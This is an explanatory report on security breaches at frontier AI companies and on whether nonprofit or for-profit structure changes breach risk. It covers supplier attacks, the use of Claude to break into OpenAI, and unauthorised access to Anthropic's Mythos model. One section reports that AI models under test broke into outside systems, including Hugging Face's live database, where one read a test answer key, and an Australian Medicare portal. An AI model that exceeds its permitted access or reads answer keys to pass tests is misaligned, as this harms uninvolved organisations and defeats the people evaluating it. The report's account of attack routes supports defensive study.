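# Data breaches at frontier AI companies, and how nonprofit or for-profit structure changes the risk

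## What AI companies hold, who wants it, and how the companies are organised

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies hold customer data, secrets about their own work, and the finished models, which are files that someone could copy. A data breach is unauthorised access to confidential data, which at these companies can be anything from an email address to a model file.

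The number of people a breach could affect has grown quickly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. By December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed that ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public*).

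The companies differ in who owns them and whose interests their directors must serve. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, Anthropic has a public purpose written into its charter, and Meta is an ordinary business. Whether these differences affect how well each company protects its data depends partly on what data it holds.

### What the companies hold

Conversations and uploaded files are the most personal data AI companies hold. Brockman said 330 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health. People also paste in contracts, payslips and drafts of difficult letters. A leak of this data harms the user, and sometimes a person who never opened an account, such as a relative whose illness the user described. The company can't undo the harm by fixing the security flaw and deleting its own copy, because a stranger who has read a diagnosis still knows it, and a blackmailer can wait years before using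 it.

Leaks of account and payment data (names, email addresses, phone numbers, passwords, card details) cause more familiar harm. Much of it can be reversed with some inconvenience, because a user can change a password and a bank can reissue a card. Names and email addresses are harder to replace, and fraudsters use them for phishing, which means sending messages that appear to come from someone the victim trusts. These messages are more convincing when they correctly name the victim's AI provider.

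Business customers hand over more, including the source code that coding assistants read. Many AI products also connect to a customer's mailbox, calendar or file store, usually through an access token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account without its password. The harm from a breach falls first on the customer's business and then on its own customers. The customer can cancel a token in minutes but can't recover what an intruder has already copied. Stolen code may also reveal weaknesses that the owner must find and repair before anyone exploits them. AI companies are likely to hold more of this data and access in future. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* credited Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers, and Brockman described OpenAI as "recommitting to" the same market.

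AI companies also hold secrets of their own. Leaks of unannounced launch dates, financial results or negotiations with a supplier hurt the company and its investors. Leaked information can't be made secret again, though much of it would lose its value once the company announced it. Research findings stay valuable for longer. If a training method took a year of failed experiments to discover, a rival that steals it saves that year, and no longer needs the stolen document once its engineers understand the method.

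Source code, meaning the programs that train the models and serve them to users, falls in between. A leak mainly harms the company, but it also harms users if the code shows an attacker how to get around a safeguard. Engineers can patch the flaws and replace any passwords left in the files, but they cannot make the design secret again.

The last asset is the model weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a hard drive from an ordinary shop. If the file is stolen, the company loses exclusive use of something it spent heavily to make. The harm to the public may be greater, because a developer's account bans, misuse monitoring and filters on dangerous requests mostly run on its own servers, and a thief who runs the model elsewhere avoids them. The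 developer can't disable the stolen copy the way it could change a stolen password, so it can only wait for newer models to make the copy obsolete.

The assets differ in whether the damage from a breach is permanent and in who bears it. A company that leaks its product plans bears the loss itself. If it leaks its users' conversations, it loses money through lawsuits and cancelled subscriptions, but the people in the conversations bear the rest of the harm. An external loss is harm from a breach that falls on people other than the company breached. Leaks of conversations and model weights combine large external losses with damage that nobody can reverse. If a company's legal form affects how carefully it guards its assets, one would expect to see the effect with these two, because a board that counts only the company's own losses will underestimate the harm from leaking them.

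### Who wants it

GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* says AI companies want to keep their secrets from hackers, rival companies and foreign governments. It helps to divide these groups further and rank them roughly by capability.

Curious individuals have the fewest resources. They look for weak security and often want little more than to see what it protects, but they sometimes get in. The person who broke into OpenAI's internal employee forum in 2023 was a private individual, according to GZERO Media. Some employees concluded that if one person could do it, a foreign adversary such as China could too.

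Criminals want money. They can sell account data, threaten to publish private files unless the company pays, or run up bills on stolen accounts. User data is more useful to them than a training method, because they have no laboratory in which to test the method.

A rival developer has a laboratory, so it can turn source code or research notes into a product, and it knows which documents are worth having. It is also identifiable and has assets that a court can seize, which gives it a reason to prefer methods short of breaking in, such as hiring the other company's researchers or sending its model a very large number of queries.

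Insiders are harder to rank by skill because they need little of it when they already have a working login and know where things are. Some employees and contractors act for themselves and others for a rival or a government, so an attacker from another class can become much more dangerous by recruiting one.

States are the most capable attackers. They can pay for years of patient work, plant or coerce insiders, and buy knowledge of software flaws that nobody has yet fixed. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors that model weights are high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that states pose threats that no company can handle alone. It draws on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked a national strategy for deterring state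 theft and sabotage as the most important priority in AI security. It also calls for public investment in protections that companies "cannot justify commercially".

That ranking records expert opinion, and three of its authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI laboratories. But the basic point does not depend on the ranking. A company can improve its security, but whatever its legal structure, it cannot expel a diplomat or threaten sanctions.

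The order is less stable than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real attacks, and the same tools can give a lone amateur skills they would once have had to learn. Gekker and colleagues also want defenders to prepare for an attacker outside the usual classes, an advanced AI system that attacks the infrastructure hosting it.

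### Breach, exposure, weight theft and distillation

News coverage tends to call every loss of data a hack, which runs together events with different causes and different remedies.

In a breach, someone sees confidential data without authorisation. The intruder in OpenAI's employee forum is an example.

An accidental exposure occurs when a company's own error makes confidential data accessible to outsiders, whether or not anyone takes it. For example, an engineer might set a storage folder to "public", and a search engine might index it. If a stranger opens the files, the exposure is also a breach. Often nobody can tell whether that happened, because the company kept no record of who opened them.

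Weight theft is a breach in which someone takes the model itself, as when an insider copies its weights to a private server. People learn little from reading a model's trillion numbers, so security engineers concentrate on preventing exfiltration, which means copying data out of the network meant to hold it.

In a distillation attack, a rival opens thousands of accounts, sends millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers, in breach of the provider's terms. The rival doesn't break in or take the model's weights, and the provider was willing to sell each answer individually. The result can still resemble theft. Zhou reports Anthropic's warning that outsiders have tried to copy its models through systematic queries, and that success would let them offer similar capabilities more cheaply and without its safety controls. Securing stored files doesn't prevent this, so providers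 have to spot suspicious customers instead. A company that counts successful distillation among its data breaches will therefore misjudge how secure its files are.

### How the companies are organised

A nonprofit is an organisation that has a stated purpose and is not allowed to distribute its surplus to owners. It can charge for its services, pay high salaries and finish the year with money left over, but it must use that money for its purpose. It can also own shares in a business.

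An ordinary company belongs to shareholders, who elect the directors and take the profits as dividends or through a rising share price. Its directors can spend as much on security as they like, and they usually justify the spending by arguing that a breach would cost the shareholders more.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, lists three things its directors must balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The people affected plausibly include a user whose conversations leak.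 But directors have a good deal of discretion, and can weigh that user's interests in good faith and still decide to spend money on computing power instead of security.

Axios considered Anthropic's PBC status more significant than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and thought it might lead some investors to value the shares less highly. There was no sign of that on the first day of trading. The shares, which Anthropic had sold at $83, opened at $111.50 and traded at about $95 that afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). However, one afternoon's prices cannot show what investors would have paid for the same business without the public purpose.

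A listed company is one whose shares the public can buy on a stock exchange. An ordinary company or a PBC can list, but a nonprofit cannot because it has no shares. A listed company must publish its accounts and, in the United States, disclose any material incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. A leak that severely harmed a few hundred users but barely affected the company's revenue might not have to be disclosed under this rule.

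In December 2026 the five companies stood as follows.

| Developer | Legal form | Parent or special body | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the board and owns part of the company | Private; confidential filing for a listing in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board | Listed on Nasdaq since November 2026 |
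| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | Alphabet | Alphabet is listed |
| Meta | Ordinary company | None | Listed |
| xAI | Subsidiary of an ordinary company | SpaceX | SpaceX has been listed since June 2026 |

On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed its offering of 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at the offer price.

OpenAI has filed for an initial public offering (IPO) but has not held one. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported the filing in June, along with a company statement that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out an IPO in 2026, citing the work still to do on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Brockman now thinks 2027 is most likely.

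xAI's position shows how trouble in one unit can reach a whole group. In a regulatory filing before its own listing, SpaceX warned that official inquiries into sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, among them one by Ireland's data protection regulator, could cost it access to some markets. According to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), it was unclear whether that meant the rocket business too or only the AI subsidiary.

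### What legal form could change

None of the five companies is simply a nonprofit. OpenAI comes closest, as a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit. It is also the only one of the five without publicly traded shares, either its own or a parent's, and it runs a chatbot with 1.2 billion users. If OpenAI had more or fewer breaches than the others, five companies would be too few to tell whether the cause was nonprofit control, private ownership or the size of its user base.

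That leaves the question of whether legal form changes the chance of a breach, its size, or only what follows it. The chance depends on how many ways in there are and how much the company spends on closing them, so legal form would have to affect it through the security budget. Size depends on how much data the company keeps, how many staff can access it and how soon someone notices an intruder. How a company earns money may matter more here than its charter. OpenAI started selling advertising in 2026 while under nonprofit control, and this may give it a commercial reason to keep more of what users tell it.

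The consequences of a breach depend on who has a right to be told and who can demand compensation. OpenAI told its employees, but not the public, about the 2023 forum intrusion. A listed company in the same position today would at least have to decide whether investors would consider the event important, though it might well decide they would not.

Bengio and colleagues found that twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management in the industry remains voluntary. When no outsider can require a precaution, it matters more who inside the company can insist on it. The company's legal form determines who that is, at least on paper.

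No study compares AI developers' security by legal form, so an answer has to draw on indirect evidence from economic theory about incentives, the law, the companies' own histories, and sectors where nonprofits and businesses do the same work. The histories come closest to direct measurement, since they at least show how intruders got in and what the companies did next.

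## Break-ins to company systems

The two best-documented break-ins at a frontier AI company both happened at OpenAI. In early 2023 a hacker entered an online forum where its staff discussed their work, and in July 2026 three security researchers reached its private code. The public learned of the 2023 case because two people talked to a newspaper, and of the 2026 case because the researchers wrote about it. A break-in at a rival would stay unknown if everyone involved kept quiet, so these two cases don't show that OpenAI is the least secure of the five companies.

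### The staff forum, 2023

The hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees talked about the company's newest technology. The fullest account is The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report that relies on two people familiar with the incident. They said the hacker took details of how OpenAI designs its technology but did not get into the systems where the company builds and houses its AI. The hacker took no information about customers or partners.

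Outsiders can't judge whether the loss of the stolen discussions was trivial or serious, because there is no public list of what the hacker read. Forum posts can't replace source code, and a thief can't run them like model weights. But colleagues also tell each other which ideas failed, which a rival laboratory would like to know.

Executives told staff about the intrusion at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They also told the board of directors, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) and a Reuters summary carried by NDTV. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The public found out when the Times published its report in July 2024, about fifteen months after the staff meeting.

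The Times' two sources said the executives stayed silent because nobody had stolen information about customers or partners. The executives also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the incident a threat to national security.

OpenAI could probably check from its own records whether the hacker had taken customer data. A company would find it much harder to establish who a hacker works for, or who might later buy what he took. The FBI has powers to investigate those questions that OpenAI lacks, so because OpenAI did not call the FBI, its executives' belief about the hacker went largely untested.

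Neither reason concerns OpenAI's public purpose. A nonprofit controlled the company in 2023, yet its executives seem to have asked the same questions that executives at a bank or an airline would ask about whether they had lost customers' data and whether the government needed to know. A company that put its mission first might have seen another reason to disclose the breach, since other laboratories faced similar intruders and could have learned from it. But the executives did inform the board, which in a company under nonprofit control is supposed to look after the public's interest. This is also a single decision, known secondhand, and silence about stolen research discussions may have been lawful because US breach laws mostly concern personal information.

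The news divided OpenAI's staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical work on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT". Both could be right, since OpenAI could have started early and still done too little.

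Views of how much a theft would harm the public have changed since 2023. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that someone else getting hold of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. By 2026 Anthropic was warning prospective investors about state-sponsored espionage against its model weights. An executive who kept quiet about a break-in in 2023 could reasonably say that the technology was not yet dangerous, but that justification would be much weaker today.

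### The help forum, 2026

On 25 July 2026 Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, researchers at the security start-up Hacktron, took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached the company's internal code repository. They had begun looking for weaknesses at frontier AI companies a few months earlier. They described the work in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026). Hacktron sells security services and benefits from the publicity, but OpenAI accepted the central finding, fixed the problem and paid for the report.

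The researchers started with the public forum where OpenAI's users help one another, which runs on software made and hosted by an outside supplier, Discourse. The software processes pictures that visitors upload, and a flaw in one of the components that do this let the researchers take control of the server with a specially made image. The component's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, but the forum was still running a version without the fix.

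The forum held little worth stealing, but a weakness in OpenAI's own login system let the researchers move from the forum into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in there. Some of those people worked for OpenAI. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to GitHub, where the company keeps its code, and that connection led to the internal repository.

All this took less than 72 hours from the initial discovery. The researchers used Claude, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 found the flaw in the image component but could not produce a reliable way to exploit it. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and the researchers had a working attack overnight, according to *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026). *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal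 report that they spent less than $3,000 on model use.

The researchers then had to prove they had access without reading anything secret. They told the employee's Codex to open a pull request, a proposed code change that other engineers can review before accepting it. The change was harmless, and OpenAI's staff could find it in their repository, where an outsider should not have been able to put it. The researchers say they looked at nothing sensitive, and OpenAI's records should show which files Codex opened.

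The researchers write that they compromised several employees' accounts, while CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) mentions one. The news report most likely describes only the account that led to the code.

The researchers submitted their report through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. They also messaged friends at OpenAI, and stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC. OpenAI confirmed a fix that evening, roughly 14 hours after the first report. It also revoked the affected login tokens and sessions, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), which would have locked out anyone still using a stolen one. Discourse had its own fix ready two days later.

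On 1 September OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. It said the award was only for the flaw on OpenAI's side, and that its bounty programme explicitly excluded testing on the Discourse forum.

OpenAI deserves credit for the quick repair, but these intruders reported themselves within hours, so the speed of the repair does not show how long a thief could have stayed inside. It also does not show whether anyone had used the same route before. OpenAI might be able to find that out from its logs, if they go back far enough.

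### How a minor service opened valuable ones

Single sign-on lets people use one account for many services. Users do not need to invent a password for each service, and the company can revoke all of an employee's access at once when they leave. However, a fault in the shared login can let an attacker who breaks into one service get into the others.

When someone signs in to a help forum this way, the login system confirms their identity to the forum. That confirmation should not work anywhere else, so that a hacker who takes over the forum can't use it to get into other services. OpenAI's login system did not keep the services separate. According to the researchers, any member of the public or employee who logged in to the forum could have lost control of their ChatGPT and Codex accounts.

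OpenAI's help forum needed stronger protection than its contents would suggest, because staff signed in to it with accounts that also opened much more valuable systems. A company that ranks its systems by the data they hold will put a help forum near the bottom, since nearly everything on it is already public, but an attacker is more interested in who signs in.

The bounty programme probably excluded the forum because a company can't easily invite strangers to attack a server that its supplier runs. But the exclusion meant that researchers who followed the rules would not test the forum, and so were less likely to discover where it led.

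Connected accounts made the possible theft much larger, because a thief who takes over an assistant may also reach every service its owner has connected to it. The researchers listed GitHub, the workplace messaging service Slack, and email among the services they could theoretically have reached. Slack might have given them staff discussions like those the 2023 hacker took. Access to email can help a thief break into other accounts, because many services send password-reset links there.

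A thief could ask the assistant to find and summarise information instead of searching by hand. These requests may also look normal to whoever monitors the system, because the employee uses the same tool every day. Companies can limit the damage by giving the assistant access to fewer files, or by requiring a second proof of identity before it opens sensitive ones, but each restriction makes the product a little less useful.

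Customers were at risk for the same reason. A forum user's ChatGPT account might contain questions about an illness or be connected to an employer's files. If criminals had found the login weakness first, much of the damage would have been an external loss. On 6 November, OpenAI announced that Hacktron, which had found the weakness, would help test the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reported.

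### The cost of the attack and the value of the code

If the researchers spent just under $3,000 on Claude and received $6,500, they had a little over $3,500 left to share between three people. In return, OpenAI learned of a way into one of its repositories. Deutscher cites Wall Street Journal sources who say the repository contains OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". Nobody has published a price for those secrets, but a competitor would presumably value them at far more than $6,500.

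The $3,000 covers only the use of the model. It leaves out the time of three experienced researchers and the months they had already spent studying AI companies, so $3,000 alone would probably not have been enough to steal OpenAI's most valuable research. A beginner with the same budget would probably not have known to look at the forum. We also do not know how many similar attempts failed, because people rarely write those up.

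Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, argues that headlines about Claude missed the failures that mattered, which were late patching and the faulty login system. He says a competent security team should have prevented both. He points out that people chose the target and worked out the route, while the model helped write one part of the attack.

That seems right about the causes, but it understates what Claude changed. The researchers could not build a reliable attack with one version of the model, but built one overnight with the next. OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes similarly about attacks in general in *The Defender's Window*, saying that AI makes longstanding security gaps easier to find and exploit. A company can leave an old flaw unfixed for years if few people have the skill and patience to use it, but doing so is becoming riskier with each new model.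 Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first, but someone has to pay for the search and make the repairs.

The bounty is also a poor guide to the value of the code. OpenAI was rewarding a report about its login system, and a bounty does not have to match what a thief could earn. A thief has to find a buyer and risks prison, while honest researchers also gain a reputation and, in Hacktron's case, further work. A bounty can persuade skilled people to spend their time on one company's systems instead of another's, but $6,500 is a small incentive for a team that can break into OpenAI.

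OpenAI raised its bug bounties in November and will now pay nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). That is about 26 times what Hacktron received, though Hacktron's report might not have qualified for the maximum reward. In the same week, OpenAI announced a "security sprint" in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use its models to attack its defences. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the summer's events changed the company's priorities.

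The value of everything within reach also differs from the loss a real attack would have caused. The researchers opened one pull request and stopped. A thief who tried to copy the whole repository might have set off an alarm, and would still have lacked the model weights, which the researchers did not report reaching.

The case shows that nonprofit control did not prevent two fairly ordinary failures at OpenAI, an outdated component and a login system that trusted the wrong thing. Both are common in businesses of every legal form. The case does not show that nonprofit control made OpenAI easier to attack. That would take similar tests of the other developers, with the same researchers and the same budget, and no such results have been published.

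### Break-ins by the companies' own models

In 2026 AI companies also became a source of breaches, when models they were testing got into other organisations' systems. In July OpenAI's models entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They reached the live database behind its service and read the answer key to a test, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. In June an OpenAI agent had already breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Google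 and Meta confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems too. The affected organisations had not agreed to take part in any test, so the harm to them and to the people in their records was an external loss.

OpenAI had less control over the news about Hugging Face than over the 2023 intrusion, because this time the victim was another company. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an attack by AI agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected it, and realised only on 20 July that its own models were responsible, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 26 August, less than six weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on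 rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

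## Breaches through suppliers and shared software

Hacktron's researchers first got into OpenAI's help forum through a weakness in software that an outside supplier made and hosted. AI companies rely on many suppliers, and an attacker who can't break into the AI company itself may find it easier to break into one of them. This is a supply-chain attack, meaning one that reaches its target through a supplier or through software the target uses.

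Suppliers can expose an AI company to a breach in three ways. Some hold copies of the company's data, which a thief can steal without breaking into the company's own systems. Others hold credentials, such as a login for testing unreleased models, and anyone who steals or misuses the login gets the same access. Suppliers also write code that the AI company installs, so an attacker who tampers with the code at its source can reach the company when its staff download it.

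### Customer records at Mixpanel

Mixpanel sells web analytics software, which records how people use a website. OpenAI used it on the site where programmers manage their use of its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models.

The attack began with a campaign of "smishing" (phishing by text message), which Mixpanel detected on 8 November 2025, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives 9 November as the date Mixpanel learned that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. Both dates could be right if Mixpanel noticed the messages a day before it noticed the theft. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* noted that Mixpanel gave no technical details, so outsiders can't tell how the text messages led to the theft of data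 about OpenAI's customers.

The file contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, the browser and operating system each person used, and the ID numbers of users and organisations. It did not contain conversations, API requests, passwords, API keys or payment details. The theft was therefore much less harmful than a leak of ChatGPT conversations would have been. But criminals can use names and organisation IDs to write convincing phishing messages, and OpenAI warned its users to watch for them.

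Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and gave it the stolen dataset on 25 November. OpenAI told the public the next day, 18 days after Mixpanel had detected the text messages. OpenAI could hardly have written to the affected users much sooner, because it needed the dataset to identify them. It could perhaps have issued a general warning earlier, but its account does not give the date of Mixpanel's first contact, so it is hard to divide the blame for the delay.

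OpenAI's first announcement said that the theft affected API users. On 19 December the company added that the theft had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent help requests or logged in to the API site. OpenAI says it had notified these people along with everyone else. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) had reported that only API users were affected and that OpenAI had not disclosed how many accounts were involved.

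OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its services and then stopped using it altogether. Mixpanel would therefore not receive later customers' details, but the attacker still had its copy of the earlier data. OpenAI also promised wider security reviews of its other suppliers and stricter requirements for them.

### Workers' records and laboratory secrets at Mercor

Mercor is a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other experts to help produce training data for AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Through this work, Mercor holds the experts' personal records and information about what its customers are trying to teach their models, both of which are valuable.

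In March 2026 hackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects a company's programs to AI services. The Record reported that, according to LiteLLM's developers, someone may have taken over an account on PyPI, a public site for downloading Python software, to distribute malicious code. The two malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for roughly 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

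That was long enough to do a lot of damage. TechInformed puts LiteLLM's downloads at nearly 95 million a month, or about 88,000 every 40 minutes on average, although many of those would have fetched an older, clean version. The malicious code searched each computer for database passwords and keys to cloud services, then sent them to the attackers. The stolen passwords and keys still worked after the bad versions were removed from PyPI, so each affected company had to find and replace its own.

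Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have about four terabytes of its data. Hausfeld, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, summarizes a legal complaint's description of the data on its page *Mercor Data Breach*. The complaint lists about 211 gigabytes of candidates' records, including Social Security numbers; about 3 terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents; and about 939 gigabytes of source code and internal systems data.

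These figures may be exaggerated. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks for security professionals, attributes the same total to Lapsus$, and a gang that wants a ransom has reason to inflate it. The complaint relies on public reporting, so it does not independently confirm the gang's claim. But Lapsus$ published samples, including what looked like internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor later acknowledged in a website notice that the incident had compromised sensitive personal data, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. In June, Mercor (2026) announced that it had completed its investigation.

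Much of the harm fell on Mercor's workers, who can replace a stolen password but not their faces or the recordings of their interviews. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers among the exposed material and counts at least seven class actions. One of the lawsuits covers more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

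The AI companies had a different worry because, according to The Next Web, the theft might have exposed how they train their models. Even without model weights, a rival could learn from Mercor's files which skills an AI company was paying experts to teach and how it graded their answers. No published evidence shows that a rival obtained the files. But within weeks, a group of outsiders had used the stolen data to help them gain access to an Anthropic model.

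### A contractor's login and Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could repair their products before a wider release, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*. (Some people already knew about the model, because Anthropic had earlier left a description of it in a publicly accessible database.)

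On the day Anthropic announced this limited release, a handful of people in a private online forum also gained access to the model. They were still using it regularly when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access on 21 April.

According to an extract on Slashdot from Bloomberg's report, one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and so had permission to use some of the company's models and testing software. The group then found Mythos by making an educated guess at its online location, based on the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. They knew that format partly from the data stolen from Mercor.

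The group probably needed both the model's location and a login, because using the model would normally require a login and a contractor who had one might not have known where to look. A company that assesses its suppliers one at a time could easily miss this combined risk, since a document describing how Anthropic names its models may seem harmless in Mercor's files and a tester's login may seem reasonable on its own.

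Bloomberg's source said the group could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, the contractor's login may have given access to more than the work required, although Anthropic has not published what the login was supposed to allow.

The source appears to be the contractor, which affects how far to trust the details. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so the claim that the group got in is well supported. The evidence that it meant no harm is the word of a participant, who said the members only wanted to play with new models, and asked Mythos for things like simple websites partly to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention.

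Nobody has reported that the group copied the model's weights. If it didn't, Anthropic could end its access by cancelling the login. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos to keep attackers from using it while defenders repaired their software, and a group with worse intentions could have used the same access to look for flaws.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model on launch* argues that the case shows the risk of restricting access to a model through suppliers' environments rather than technical controls. That seems right, though the two overlap. Anthropic could approve each person separately for each model and let the approval expire when the job ends, but it would still have to trust those people, because nobody can evaluate a model without using it.

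David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, so a leak was bound to happen. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model. A Chinese agency might well have wanted access, but one contractor's misuse of a login is not evidence that it succeeded, so his conclusion is a guess.

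### Malicious code from TanStack

TanStack is a collection of free software components that programmers use to build websites. In May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

The attackers abused the automated system that builds and publishes new versions of TanStack. An unsafe setting let code proposed by outsiders run with privileges it should not have had. The attackers exploited this setting, planted malicious files in temporary storage that later builds reuse, and stole an access token while the system was running. Anyone who then installed one of the new versions got the attackers' code from the usual, trusted source.

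Malware from the TanStack npm supply chain attack infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the attackers accessed some of the internal code repositories open to those employees and copied "limited credential material" from them. OpenAI says the attackers took no other information or code, and it found no evidence that they accessed user data or the systems that run its products, or that they altered its software.

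The repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to digitally sign its software so that phones and computers can confirm who made it. A criminal with a stolen certificate and its secret key could pass off a fake ChatGPT app as OpenAI's. OpenAI does not say outright that the attackers copied the signing keys, but it replaced the certificates as a precaution and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

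Because OpenAI was replacing the certificate, it told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. On that date it would cancel the old certificate, and Macs would start blocking apps signed with it. OpenAI waited because cancelling the certificate immediately could have stopped people from installing or opening genuine apps. In the meantime, it arranged to block new notarisations, the approvals a Mac checks for before opening a downloaded program. A fake app would then fail to open unless the user deliberately overrode the warning.

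OpenAI was already installing a defence that would have prevented the infection. After an earlier attack through Axios, a software library unrelated to the news outlet, it began setting employees' computers to block newly released packages, but the two affected devices did not yet have the setting. A short delay works because malicious versions are often available only briefly. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for only 40 minutes, so a company that waited one day before installing any new version would have missed them.

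Waiting is also risky, though, because new versions contain security fixes. OpenAI was harmed in May by installing a new version too quickly. In July, Hacktron got into its help forum because OpenAI had kept using an old version for too long. A company can delay ordinary updates and install urgent fixes quickly, but then someone has to read the announcements and decide which updates are urgent.

OpenAI published a detailed account of this attack in 2026. It was much less open about the 2023 theft from its staff forum, though in both cases it believed that no customer data had been taken. Its attitude may have changed, but it also had little choice in 2026, because it could not ask every Mac user to update by a deadline without giving a reason.

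### Why one supplier can expose several rivals

Competing AI companies buy from many of the same suppliers. A supplier that has already recruited thousands of doctors and lawyers can serve three laboratories more cheaply than each laboratory could recruit its own. Free software saves even more, because companies do not have to pay engineers to rewrite components they can download. These choices make sense for each company, but together they leave several rivals' secrets dependent on one supplier's security.

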